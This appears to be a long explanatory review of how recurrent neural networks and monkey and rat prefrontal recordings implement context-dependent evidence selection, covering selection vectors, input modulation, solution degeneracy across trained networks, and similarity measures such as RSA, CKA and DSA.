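To find a mechanism that fitted these observations, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a simplified version of the task. The network received one noisy number for motion, another for colour, and two inputs that indicated the context. Its target output at the end of the stimulus was +1 or −1, depending on the relevant evidence. The training did not specify how the network should ignore the irrelevant feature, and that feature's input entered the network at full strength.

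The trained network's trajectories resembled the monkeys' in the main respects. They moved along a single choice axis in both contexts, and both stimulus features, relevant or not, pushed them sideways. But the monkeys' sideways signals faded before the dots disappeared, whereas the network's lasted as long as the input. The researchers suggested that the monkeys' sensory input weakens once they have decided.

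The researchers knew every connection in the network, so they could work out how it ignored the irrelevant feature. They searched for fixed points, patterns of activity that stay the same when no evidence arrives. In each context these points formed a line attractor along the choice axis, like the one in the network trained on the mouse task. The network's position on that line represents the running total of evidence.

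Near a fixed point, a linear rule approximates how the activity changes when no evidence arrives:

dr/dt = M r

Here r lists how far each unit's activity is from its value at the fixed point, and M is a matrix that depends on the connections. Let ρ be the direction of the line attractor. Activity that lies along ρ stays where it is, so M ρ = 0, and activity in every other independent mode of the network dies away. The matrix also has a partner vector s, the selection vector, with the property that s M = 0 (it is the left eigenvector of M with eigenvalue zero, and ρ is the right one). It follows that

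d(s·r)/dt = s·(M r) = 0

so the quantity s·r never changes between pulses of evidence. (The dot product s·r multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results.) Suppose that a brief pulse of evidence moves the activity from the fixed point to r = i, where i is the input vector. At that moment s·r equals s·i. Once everything else has died away, the activity lies on the line at some distance a from the start, so r = a ρ. If s is scaled so that s·ρ = 1, then s·r = a. Since s·r has not changed, a = s·i.

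The dot product s·i is therefore the lasting effect of a pulse on the running total. A pulse at right angles to s has no lasting effect, however large it is. In the trained network, the motion input entered in the same way in both contexts, but s changed direction with the context. In the motion context, s lined up with the motion input and was at right angles to the colour input. In the colour context, s lined up with the colour input and was at right angles to the motion input. A motion pulse pushed the activity off the line in both contexts. As the activity settled back, it moved further along the line if motion was relevant and returned to where it started if motion was irrelevant.

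The researchers trained another network on strong evidence only, without internal noise, and it still selected the relevant feature by turning its selection vector. But it didn't need to accumulate evidence for long and did not form a line attractor. Instead, its activity started near an unstable point and moved quickly towards one of the two answers.

Mante and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex might select evidence in this way, but allowed that the brain may have several selection mechanisms. In a talk earlier that year, William Newsome, the study's senior author, asked whether the brain really works like this and answered "we don't know", according to a report by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2013).

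### Three ways to make relevant evidence count

The formula s·i shows that turning the selection vector isn't the only solution. The product can also change with context if the input i changes. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) used this fact to map out the possible solutions. For a given feature, they compared the effect of a pulse when the feature is relevant with its effect when it is irrelevant:

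Δ(s·i) = s(rel)·i(rel) − s(irr)·i(irr)

A network that does the task must make this difference positive. With a bar for the average over the two contexts and Δ for the difference between them, ordinary algebra gives

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

The first term comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the selection vector. Pagan and colleagues then split Δi into a part that runs along the choice axis and a part perpendicular to it, which gives three components:

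- Direct input modulation, s̄·Δi∥, is a change in the input along the choice axis.
- Indirect input modulation, s̄·Δi⊥, is a change in the input perpendicular to the choice axis.
- Selection-vector modulation, Δs·ī, is a change in the network's own dynamics.

A two-dimensional network shows how they differ. Let the choice axis be (1,0), so the first coordinate is the running total, and let activity along the second coordinate decay with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. If s = (1,1), the activity lost from the second coordinate is added to the first. If s = (1,0), it decays without affecting the total. In all three cases below, a pulse has a lasting effect of 0 when it is irrelevant and 1 when it is relevant.

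| Component | Irrelevant context | Relevant context | Difference in total at 0 ms | At 100 ms | At 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input | s = (1,1), i = (0,0) | s = (1,1), i = (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect input | s = (1,1), i = (0,0) | s = (1,1), i = (0,1) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Selection vector | s = (1,0), i = (0,1) | s = (1,1), i = (0,1) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Only direct input modulation separates the contexts immediately. With indirect input modulation and selection-vector modulation, the total is the same in both contexts just after the pulse, and the difference grows as the activity settles. These two mechanisms give identical curves along the choice axis, so measuring that axis alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

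A network can also mix the components. If s goes from (1,0) to (1,1) while i goes from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), the effect again rises from 0 to 1, and half of the rise comes from direct input modulation and half from selection-vector modulation. Pagan and colleagues therefore represent each solution as a point in a triangle. Each corner is a solution that uses only one component, and a network's position shows how much each component contributes.

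Where to look in the brain for the effect of context also depends on the component. Selection-vector modulation must happen inside the region that makes the decision, because it changes that region's dynamics. Input modulation can happen elsewhere, for example in a sensory area or on the pathway from it.

### How input modulation can escape notice

The monkeys' activity counted against early selection, but it doesn't rule out input modulation, because only the part of the input that lies along s affects the choice. Suppose that we add a third dimension to the example and that s = (1,1,0). An irrelevant input of (0,0,3) then adds 0 to the total and a relevant input of (0,1,3) adds 1, although the relevant input is only about 5% larger and points only about 18° away. An experimenter would see a strong signal of about the same size in both contexts and might reasonably conclude that context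 does not affect the input.

A larger input can even have a smaller lasting effect. With s = (1,1), an input of (−2,2) has no lasting effect, while the much smaller (0,1) has an effect of 1. Pagan and colleagues make this point against studies that infer early selection from a weaker signal in the irrelevant context. Whether the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the decision region is still disputed, and they cite experiments on both sides.

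The monkeys' trajectories are therefore evidence against a large change in the input, such as removing the irrelevant feature altogether, but they do not rule out a small change in the right direction.

### Why the 2013 analysis could find only one answer

The original analysis of the network had a blind spot of its own, which Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) explain in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*. Each unit in a recurrent network has an activation, x, which is the total input it receives, and an activity, r = g(x), which is its output and corresponds roughly to a firing rate. The function g is usually a curve that flattens out when the input is very large or very small. Near a fixed point, one can write a linear rule for either quantity:

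x(next) = W D x + u

r(next) = D W r + D u

Here x and r are measured from the fixed point, W holds the connections among the units, and u is the incoming evidence. D lists the slope of g at the fixed point for each unit, and this slope sets how strongly the unit responds to a small change in its input. The context input moves each unit to a different point on the curve of g, so D depends on the context.

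The evidence enters the rule for x as u in every context, but it enters the rule for r as D u, which changes with context. Suppose g is tanh and a unit has x = 0 in one context and x = 1.5 in the other. The slope of g there is 1 in the first context and about 0.18 in the second. A pulse of 0.1 raises the unit's activation x by 0.1 in both contexts, but it raises the unit's activity r by 0.1 in the first and only about 0.018 in the second.

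Mante and colleagues had used the rule for x. Their network's input connections were fixed, so under that rule the input could not change with context, and the whole effect of context had to come from the selection vector. Any network with fixed input connections would have been classified as using 100% selection-vector modulation.

The two rules describe the same network and agree on the lasting effect of every pulse. They differ in how they divide a change between the input and the dynamics, so this division depends partly on the choice of rule. There is still a good reason to prefer the rule for r when comparing networks with brains, because electrodes record spikes and r corresponds to a firing rate.

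### A thousand trained networks and some made to order

Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis with the rule for r. They trained 1,000 networks of 100 units, each from different random connections, on a version of the task with pulses of evidence. All of the networks learned the task with high accuracy, and they clustered near the selection-vector corner of the triangle. The 2013 description was therefore fair for most networks that this kind of training produces, even though the original method could not have shown otherwise.

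The researchers then built networks that training rarely produces. They started from a trained network, for which they could calculate the selection vector and the slopes D in each context. Given these, each of the three components depends linearly on the strengths of the input connections. They could therefore calculate the input connections that would give any chosen mixture while ensuring that irrelevant pulses had no lasting effect. The recurrent connections could stay as they were. One recurrent network can thus support any of the solutions, depending on which units receive the evidence.

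These engineered networks did the task well wherever they lay in the triangle, with psychometric curves like those of real animals. Targeted dimensionality reduction gave trajectories resembling the monkeys' for all of them. This resemblance had made selection-vector modulation the leading candidate, but the other solutions produce it too. One reason is that the analysis averages over whole trials. Evidence arrives throughout a trial, so the immediate and delayed effects of many pulses blend into one smooth rise along the choice axis.

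The engineered networks show that these mechanisms are possible, but not that any brain uses them. One could still argue that selection-vector modulation is more likely in animals because learning tends to find it. That argument assumes that animal learning favours the same solutions as network training, and testing that assumption requires evidence from animals.

### Pulses of sound in rats

Pagan and colleagues looked for that evidence in rats. A rat held its nose in a central port while very short tones played at random moments for 1.3 seconds, at about 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either high or low. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to turn to the side that had played more tones. In others, it had to turn right if more of the tones were high and left if more were low. Most of the rats learned the task within two to five months.

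The recordings came from seven rats. Five had electrodes in the frontal orienting fields, a region that may correspond to the monkey's frontal eye field, and two had them in the medial prefrontal cortex. Using light to switch off the frontal orienting fields on both sides of the brain in three rats impaired their performance, so the region matters for the task. The analysis used on the monkey data produced similar trajectories from the rats' activity, and irrelevant evidence was clearly visible in them.

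Because the exact time of every tone was known, the researchers could use regression to estimate how each neuron's firing changed in the 650 milliseconds after a single tone. They projected the population's response onto the choice axis for each context, then subtracted the irrelevant response from the relevant one. A difference that is flat from the start suggests direct input modulation, while one that starts near zero and grows suggests one of the other two components. They summarised the shape by the slope of a fitted straight line, which reliably tracked the share of direct input modulation in the engineered networks.

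The slopes differed widely from rat to rat, although all the rats did the task well. A rat's slope for location also didn't predict its slope for frequency. In the theory, each feature has its own input vector, so the same animal can use a different mixture for each feature. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single mechanism even within one rat.

The theory also predicts a link between these neural differences and behaviour. Suppose a rat commits to a choice when the tones end. With direct input modulation, context affects a late tone as much as an early one, because it changes the tone's effect on the total immediately. With the other components, context needs time to act. If the time constant is 100 milliseconds, a tone played 50 milliseconds before the end produces only about 39% of the full difference between contexts (1 − e^−0.5). Context should therefore influence the rat's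 choices less for tones near the end of the sound, and this drop should be largest in rats whose neural difference grows most slowly.

The researchers tested this with separate sets of tones, taking the neural measure from the first half of the sound and the behavioural measure from the second half. Across the seven rats and two features, the two slopes had a correlation of −0.73, in the predicted direction. This is the study's most persuasive result, because neither measure was fitted to the other and there was no obvious reason to expect the link without the theory. The differences between rats are also unlikely to be only recording noise, since noise in one measure would not correlate with the other.

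The small number of animals still limits the evidence. There are only 14 points, two from each rat, and even if we treat them as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.33 to −0.91. For location or frequency alone, the correlation was −0.71, with p between 0.05 and 0.1. The recordings were also very uneven, with 2,047 of the 3,495 neurons coming from one rat and 54 from another.

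### What the rat recordings leave open

The pulse analysis places an animal on only one dimension of the triangle, from fast to slow, so it can't separate indirect input modulation from selection-vector modulation, which the 2013 study was supposed to have done. To separate them, researchers would have to estimate the selection vector in each context. Pagan and colleagues suggest recording many neurons at once and fitting models of the population's dynamics to single trials.

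Very fast dynamics could also be mistaken for direct input modulation. The researchers counted spikes in 20-millisecond bins. If a network settled with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, about 98% of its response would be over within one bin, so a change in the selection vector would look immediate. Pagan and colleagues reply that the speed varied smoothly across rats, which suggests that the dynamics in most of them were slow enough to measure.

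The split between direct and indirect input modulation also assumes that the line attractor points in the same direction in both contexts. If it doesn't, there are two choice axes, and "along the choice axis" has no single meaning. The assumption fits these rats well, since the average angle between the axes was 1.6° and in six of the seven rats it was not significantly different from zero. It may not hold everywhere. Pagan and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys' parietal cortex in which the choice axis turned between two contexts and was also curved. They extend the theory to choice axes that turn, which adds a fourth component and makes the triangle a tetrahedron.

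The theory also uses linear rules to describe activity near a line attractor, so it can't be expected to cover a whole trial. In the rats, choice-related activity followed an almost straight line while the tones played and curved only later, and the analysis covers only the straight part. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, had found a similar sequence in the prefrontal cortex, with a phase of linear accumulation followed by one of rotation.

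### Two explanations of the same monkey recordings

The researchers who fitted models directly to the 2013 monkey recordings reached a similar impasse. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) did not train a network on the task. They used a data-fitted model instead, which describes the population by a small number of hidden variables x:

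x(next) = A x + B u

The matrix A describes the dynamics within the region, u is the evidence, and B determines how the evidence enters. Another matrix turns the hidden variables into the firing of each recorded unit. The researchers estimated all of these, including u, from the recordings.

They compared versions of the model in which the context could change only the dynamics A (as in the 2013 network), only the input directions B, both, or neither. The model fitted much worse when neither could change. The version that changed only A and the version that changed only B fitted the recordings about equally well, and both reproduced the trajectories that targeted dimensionality reduction had revealed. Letting both change did not improve the fit.

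The fits accounted for only about 27% of the variance in the firing rates, which were noisy and came partly from units that hardly fired. A much more flexible model did little better, so the low figure is probably due more to noise in the recordings than to a fault in the linear models.

In the model with changing inputs, small changes were enough. Motion was about 38% weaker when irrelevant than when relevant, and colour about 22% weaker. The input directions also turned by about 33° for motion and 25° for colour. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues note that reductions of this size fall within the range of some effects of attention on sensory areas. However, Mante and colleagues also recorded from area MT in monkey A and reported no evidence of consistent changes in firing rates there. That counts against a weaker motion signal in MT, although their paper doesn't show the data.

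Soldado-Magraner and colleagues tested whether their method could recognise a known mechanism by applying it to the simulated activity of a trained network like the one from 2013. Nothing in that network changed the incoming evidence, yet the model with changing inputs again fitted as well as the model with changing dynamics. But the model with changing inputs needed a very large number of hidden variables and extreme settings to fit the network's activity, and it didn't need these to fit the monkeys' activity. This is weak evidence that the monkeys' brains don't work exactly like the network, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right for the monkeys.

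The fits also revealed ways in which the trained network differed from the monkeys:

- The monkeys' activity carried information about how strong the evidence was as well as which way it pointed, so each input needed at least two dimensions. The network's inputs were mostly one-dimensional.
- In the monkeys, the evidence first affected a set of fast-fading patterns and then passed to slower ones that held the choice. The network showed no such handover.
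- Slowly fading patterns made up 35–55% of the total in the monkeys and 20–22% in the network.

A trained network can therefore reproduce the trajectories that researchers chose to look at and still differ from the neural data in features they had not looked for. Researchers disagree about the timing of one such feature, rotating activity. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues place it early in the trial, and Aoi and colleagues place it late.

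The two fitted models predict different responses to a brief disturbance of the activity. In simulations, a disturbance grew for a while before fading if context changed the dynamics, and faded straight away if context changed the inputs. If context changed both, the result was in between. An experimenter could test this without any new modelling by measuring the growth directly from the recorded activity.

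### Smaller circuits with the same trajectories

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) tried to make the mechanism easier to see by fitting the activity of a large network with a small circuit. The circuit's parts stand for the variables in the task, such as the context, each kind of evidence and the choice, and the connections between them suggest how one variable affects another. In recurrent networks trained on a context-dependent task, they found that the part for the context inhibits the response to irrelevant evidence. When they changed a large network's connections based on the small circuit, the large network's behaviour changed as predicted.

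That test supports the explanation of the network much more strongly than a good fit would, but it is evidence only about how those networks work. Pagan and colleagues place an idealised version of the circuit at the corner for pure indirect input modulation, whereas Mante and colleagues had found selection-vector modulation in a network trained on much the same task. Differences in the networks and in the methods of analysis may explain some of the disagreement.

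Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, restricted the connections between units. In a network of rank one, the connection matrix has the form m nᵀ/N, where m and n are lists with one entry for each of the N units. The units affect one another only through a single number, the sum of their activity weighted by n. A pulse can have a lasting effect only by changing this number, so the selection vector points along n in every context.

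Zhang and colleagues trained many rank-one networks, which could still do the task. All of them used input modulation, and their selection vectors pointed in the same direction in both contexts. Even so, their activity carried a clear signal of the irrelevant evidence, as the monkeys' did. Zhang and colleagues then built a rank-three network by hand, with an additional pathway for each feature. In each pathway, a pulse of evidence first changes a separate variable, and the context controls how strongly that variable affects the decision. This network used only selection-vector modulation, but its averaged trajectories looked much like those of the rank-one networks.

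The restriction on the connections therefore determined which mechanism training could find. A researcher who had trained only rank-one networks in 2013 could have matched the monkeys' trajectories just as well and proposed input modulation for the prefrontal cortex. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of network to identify signs of selection-vector modulation, in single units and in whole populations, that experimenters could look for in recordings from tasks with pulses of evidence.

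## When equally good networks differ inside, which one is the model?

The rank-one networks of Zhang and colleagues and most of the networks that Pagan and colleagues trained used different mechanisms to do the same task. This is an example of solution degeneracy, in which networks perform the same task equally well but differ inside.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, observe that researchers have traditionally analyzed a single trained network, assuming that others would have turned out the same. If that assumption is wrong, the mechanism a researcher proposes for the brain depends partly on the network's random initial connection strengths. Different initial strengths might have led to another hypothesis that matched the animal's accuracy just as well.

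Agreement among networks isn't necessarily reassuring. A hundred networks may all work the same way because the task has only one good solution, or because it has many and the training method always leads to the same one.

### The early surveys

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 random starts for each of 96 combinations of architecture, size and other design choices. One task was a version of the context-dependent task that Mante and colleagues gave their network. In another, the network had to remember the latest value on each of three channels, and in the third it had to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency.

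The researchers first compared the networks' activity using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which reduces each network's activity to its main patterns and measures how strongly those patterns correlate between networks. The networks clustered by architecture and by the response function of their units, so the layout of the activity depended on design choices unrelated to the task.

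The fixed points varied much less. In the memory task, the great majority of networks had the same number of fixed points, including a stable one for each of the eight combinations of values to remember. In the context task, every architecture formed an approximate line attractor, as the 2013 network had. The simplest networks added up the evidence with a single slowly fading pattern of activity, while networks with gates used many.

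This result supported the practice of inferring a mechanism from one network's fixed points. But the comparison works only between networks with the same number of fixed points, and the researchers left out the few memory networks whose number differed. Fixed points also don't fully determine the mechanism. The networks that Pagan and colleagues engineered from a single trained network all share its fixed points but select evidence in quite different ways.

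Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found more variety with other tasks. They first trained a two-unit network, from 10,000 random initializations, to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in ten units of time. Some networks came to rest near the target, some went round a loop that passed near it, and others passed through the target and then decayed to zero. All of these networks are correct when tested and differ only in what they do afterwards.

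They then trained 400 networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one, delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and indicates which was larger. Some networks stored the size of the first pulse by holding their activity almost still. In others, the activity kept circling, with a different loop for each size. The two kinds did equally well on the trained range, but with larger pulses and longer delays, the output of a circling network began to oscillate. On another task, reproducing a time interval, 93% of the 400 networks used one of four types of solution.

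On the context task, however, Turner and colleagues also found only differences of degree. They suggested that a task allows less variety among networks if it requires an informative output at every moment, as in the 2019 survey, than if it requires one answer at the end. A monkey judging random dots answers once, so if they are right, its task should allow more variety. None of these researchers trained networks on the plain random-dot task.

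### How to score likeness

Researchers need a score to judge whether two networks are alike inside, or whether a network is like a brain. Each system's data form a table, with a row for each stimulus or moment and a column for each unit or neuron. The two tables often have different numbers of columns, and a column in one has no natural match in the other. Every score therefore has to ignore some differences between the tables, and which differences it ignores depends on the score.

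Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without matching their individual units. It calculates how similar each system's activity patterns are for every pair of stimuli, then correlates the two sets of similarities.

Linear regression predicts each unit in one system from a weighted sum of the units in the other. With X and Y as the two tables and M as the table of weights, the score is

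r² = 1 − min over M of ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

where ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. It equals 1 for a perfect prediction, and it can differ depending on which system predicts which.

Shape distances are stricter because they let the researcher rotate or reflect one system's cloud of activity patterns, and in some versions rescale it, but not stretch it in one direction only. The distance is the mismatch that remains. One version expresses it as an angle, which is 0° when the two clouds have the same shape.

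A small example shows how far apart these scores can be. Suppose a stimulus has a motion m and a colour c, each either +1 or −1, which makes four possible stimuli. Four networks, each with two hidden units, respond as follows.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | m | c | unit 1 |
| B | m + 3c | c | unit 1 − 3 × unit 2 |
| C | m | 0 | unit 1 |
| D | m | c | unit 2 |

Networks A, B and C always report the motion, and network D always reports the colour. Applying the scores to the hidden units gives these results (for RSA, the similarity of two patterns is their dot product).

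| Pair | Same output? | RSA correlation | First predicts second (r²) | Second predicts first (r²) | Shape distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40° |
| A and C | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45° |
| B and C | yes | −0.39 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 72° |
| A and D | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0° |

Networks B and C give the same answer to every stimulus, yet RSA gives them a negative correlation because colour dominates B's activity and is absent from C's. Regression rates A and B as identical. Only one pair is rated identical by every score, and the two networks in that pair give different answers.

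Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for networks with two layers of connections and no nonlinearity. Such a network computes y = W₂W₁x, and its hidden activity is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, a network with the connections QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ gives the same output, since Q⁻¹Q cancels, but its hidden activity is Qh. Network B comes from A in this way. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activity for a set of items into the shape of an elephant without changing any output. They also reshaped the activity of a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units, which recognised handwritten digits, into a picture of two elephants without changing its answers to the training set.

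### When the scores can be trusted

Braun and colleagues showed that the most economical solutions to a task, such as those with the smallest connections overall, all have the same pattern of similarities between stimuli, so RSA gives a consistent result for them. They also found that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noise in the stimulus pushes a network or a brain towards these solutions. Networks A, B and C compute the same function, so noise in the stimulus affects them all equally.

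Noise in the connections favours economy. If each connection in the example varies slightly and independently with variance σ², the average squared error is about 3σ² for C, 4σ² for A and 31σ² for B. B's error is largest because it has to cancel a large colour signal exactly, and small errors in its connections spoil the cancellation. Synapses in the brain are noisy, which is a reason to expect economical solutions there. Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias that researchers would have to justify in each case, rather than a general law.

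Comparisons of larger networks have the same problem as the example. In the 2019 survey, SVCCA rated some untrained networks, which could not do the task at all, as closer to trained networks than trained networks with different response functions were to each other. Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among equally good solutions and found that regression scores depended mainly on how economical the solutions were, and less on whether the two networks being compared computed the same function.

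*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites a comparison by Soni and colleagues of similarity scores across many vision networks. Regression scores correlated at 0.73 with RSA scores and at 0.67 with scores from centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA. RSA and CKA scores correlated at 0.64. The choice of score can therefore change which network looks most like the brain. In another comparison the paper cites, RSA and CKA tracked the networks' behaviour better than regression did. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the many poorly performing networks in that sample. They predict the reverse for networks that do hard tasks well, but nobody has yet confirmed this prediction.

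RSA, CKA and regression all treat activity as a set of snapshots, and a running total is a process. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares how activity changes from one moment to the next. In the version that Huang and colleagues used, the researcher keeps the main patterns of each network's activity and adds copies from recent time steps, which helps a linear rule to approximate nonlinear dynamics. The researcher then fits a matrix A that predicts the next step from the present one. The distance between two networks is

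d = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where C is any rotation or reflection. Two networks that do the same thing in rotated coordinates have a distance of zero.

One perfect accumulator has two units, a and b. At each step a keeps its value and b loses half of its own. A copy rotated by 45° follows the rule a(next) = 0.75a + 0.25b and b(next) = 0.25a + 0.75b. The entries look different, but d = 0 between the two. If a in the original instead loses a tenth of its value per step, d from the original is 0.1. If a keeps its value and also gains the half that b loses, d ≈ 0.38. This last change turns the selection vector from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so DSA can detect the kind of difference that the 2013 analysis was about.

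It would still miss other differences. Two networks with the same matrix A can receive their evidence through different units, as can happen with direct and indirect input modulation. If the fitted matrix captures only the networks' own dynamics, d is zero for them too. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes revising the method to compare dynamical systems by conjugacy. Two systems are conjugate if a reversible change of coordinates, not necessarily a rotation, turns one into the other. By that standard, the accumulator with d ≈ 0.38 is the same system as the original.

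### Variety across 3,400 networks

Huang and colleagues measured solution degeneracy in 3,400 simple recurrent networks. For each condition, they trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting connections, and stopped training each one soon after it reached a fixed level of error. The four tasks were remembering the latest value on several channels, delayed discrimination, producing sine waves, and path integration (tracking position from speed and direction).

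They measured variety at three levels. For the dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. For the connections, they used the distance

d = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

where W₁ and W₂ hold the recurrent connections of the two networks and P renumbers the units, since the numbering is arbitrary. For behaviour, they tested the networks on trials twice as long as those in training (in delayed discrimination, with twice the delay) and took the standard deviation of their errors. This behavioural measure records only how large a network's errors are, so two networks that fail on different trials can still count as alike.

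The researchers then varied the difficulty of the task, the size of the networks and two aspects of training. One was feature learning, which is how much a network reshapes its internal activity during training. A network that does little of this relies on the random patterns it started with. The other was regularization, here a penalty that pushes the connections towards low rank or many zeros.

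| Change | Dynamics across networks | Connections across networks | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger networks | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Regularization | more alike | more alike | more alike |

On harder tasks, the networks' connections moved further from their random starting values, which may explain why harder tasks had opposite effects on dynamics and connections. Networks that move far from different starting points tend to end up far apart, even if they arrive at similar dynamics. To test this, Huang and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning without changing the task, and found the same pattern for dynamics and connections. Stronger feature learning also made behaviour on the longer trials worse and more varied,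 which they suggest may be due to overfitting. Networks with similar dynamics on the trained trials may therefore still behave differently on other trials.

In ordinary training, a larger network also does less feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers scaled the training so that feature learning stayed constant.

Some of the apparent convergence in dynamics may come from the measure, DSA. To estimate the DSA distance between identical networks, Huang and colleagues split each network's activity into two halves and compared them. These distances were about ten times smaller than those between different networks, so the networks do differ. But the baseline distances also fell as the tasks became harder, from about 0.012 to 0.008 in the channel-memory task and from about 0.030 to 0.014 in path integration. If the scale of DSA shrinks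 on harder tasks, some convergence would appear even if the networks were no more alike. SVCCA, applied to the same networks, did not show the same trends. Huang and colleagues argue that DSA is the better guide because recurrent networks compute through change over time. That is reasonable, but it makes their main result depend on one measure.

Delayed discrimination, which researchers have long given to monkeys, is the only one of the four tasks that requires a decision, because the network must choose between two answers. But the network receives each value only once, so it has no stream of noisy evidence to add up. Path integration does involve adding up, but the network outputs its position rather than making a choice. It is therefore hard to tell from these results whether networks trained on random dots would all accumulate evidence in the same way.

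### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Huang and colleagues take their results as support for the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) to explain why trained networks resemble brains. According to the principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it (hence the name), so any two systems that succeed are more likely to be alike. If the principle holds, a network and a brain that both do a hard task well should share a mechanism, even though they learned the task differently.

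Yamins and Nayebi have since proved a version of it for layered networks. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map turns the activity of one into that of the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from scale. Their theorems apply to minimal networks, in which no unit duplicates or can replace another. If two such networks are weakly aligned in a late layer, then, except in rare special cases, their earlier layers are strongly aligned as well. The argument works backwards from layer to layer. If two networks differed in an earlier layer, the nonlinearity would turn the difference into one that no linear map could remove. They conclude that on hard enough tasks the choice of score matters little and convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable.

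This conclusion assumes that brains are minimal, which Yamins and Nayebi list as an open question. It also assumes that the task is hard, but most perceptual decision tasks are easy. Yamins and Nayebi advise neuroscientists to move from simplified laboratory tasks to complex ones with natural stimuli. That would have a drawback, because tests like those of Hyafil and colleagues need samples of known strength.

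The evidence from Huang and colleagues supports the principle less than it first seems to. They made tasks harder by adding more channels of the same kind, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output, all of which add constraints without allowing new strategies. Turner and colleagues had pointed out that a more complex task could also permit more algorithms. Huang and colleagues recognise this limit and propose testing tasks that have several qualitatively different solutions.

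The results for larger networks also show that the solutions reached by training don't reflect the full variety of solutions that exist. A large network can do anything a small one can, for example by leaving its extra units silent, so it must have at least as many possible solutions. Yet the larger networks were more alike, so something in the training must have made them similar. The principle is about the solutions that exist, whereas Huang and colleagues counted the ones that training reached.

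Regularization raises a similar problem. It made networks agree, but so did Zhang and colleagues' restriction to rank one, and a different constraint may make them agree on a different answer.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) deliberately looked for other solutions. They trained a reference network in the usual way, then trained a second network on the same task with a penalty that increased with how well a linear regression on its activity could predict the reference network's activity. They trained a third network to differ from both.

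The penalty had to be chosen carefully, because a network can keep a copy of the reference solution and still score as different if it adds a lot of irrelevant activity. That activity can push RSA and CKA scores arbitrarily close to zero, along with the regression score when the reference network's activity is used to predict the other network's. Qian and Pehlevan therefore ran the regression in the other direction, since the reference solution can always be predicted from a network that still contains it. They also left out the part of the activity that drives the output, which any successful network has to share.

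One task was context-dependent integration, with a running total as the output. All 40 normally trained networks, from ten random starts at each of four scales of starting connections, formed the familiar line attractors. The penalised network oscillated instead of holding its total at fixed points, and its activity in the two contexts differed in the shape of its path, not its location. By DSA, this network was much further from the ordinary ones than they were from each other. On some tasks, such alternative networks did better than the ordinary ones in difficult conditions or conditions outside their training, so they can't be dismissed for poorer performance.

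Agreement among the 40 ordinary networks was therefore not evidence that the task has only one solution. Qian and Pehlevan attribute the agreement to a bias in training towards simple solutions, which a brain may not share.

An alternative network is useful once someone compares it with recordings. In ordinary networks, a researcher could read the strength of both the relevant and the irrelevant evidence from stable directions in the activity. In the penalised network, the estimates of the irrelevant evidence were often wrong. Mante and colleagues' recordings from monkeys showed orderly signals for both features in both contexts, so on this point the monkeys resemble the ordinary networks. This supports the line attractor better than another 40 networks trained in the usual way would, because the recordings could have matched the penalised network instead.

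### Could the variety stand for individuals?

Animals also differ from one another, and some researchers want to use the differences between networks to study the differences between animals. Wierda, Dora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* that most experiments treat differences between subjects as noise and average them away, and that modellers usually do the same with networks.

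Two hundred networks were trained on a perceptual decision that rats have also learned. The subject receives a series of flashes, clicks or both, and judges whether the rate is above or below 12.5 per second. The networks received a noisy signal whose size represented the rate, and made a choice when one of two outputs exceeded the other by 0.2. Each network had 120 excitatory units and 30 inhibitory ones. All 200 had the same training, and only their random starting connections differed.

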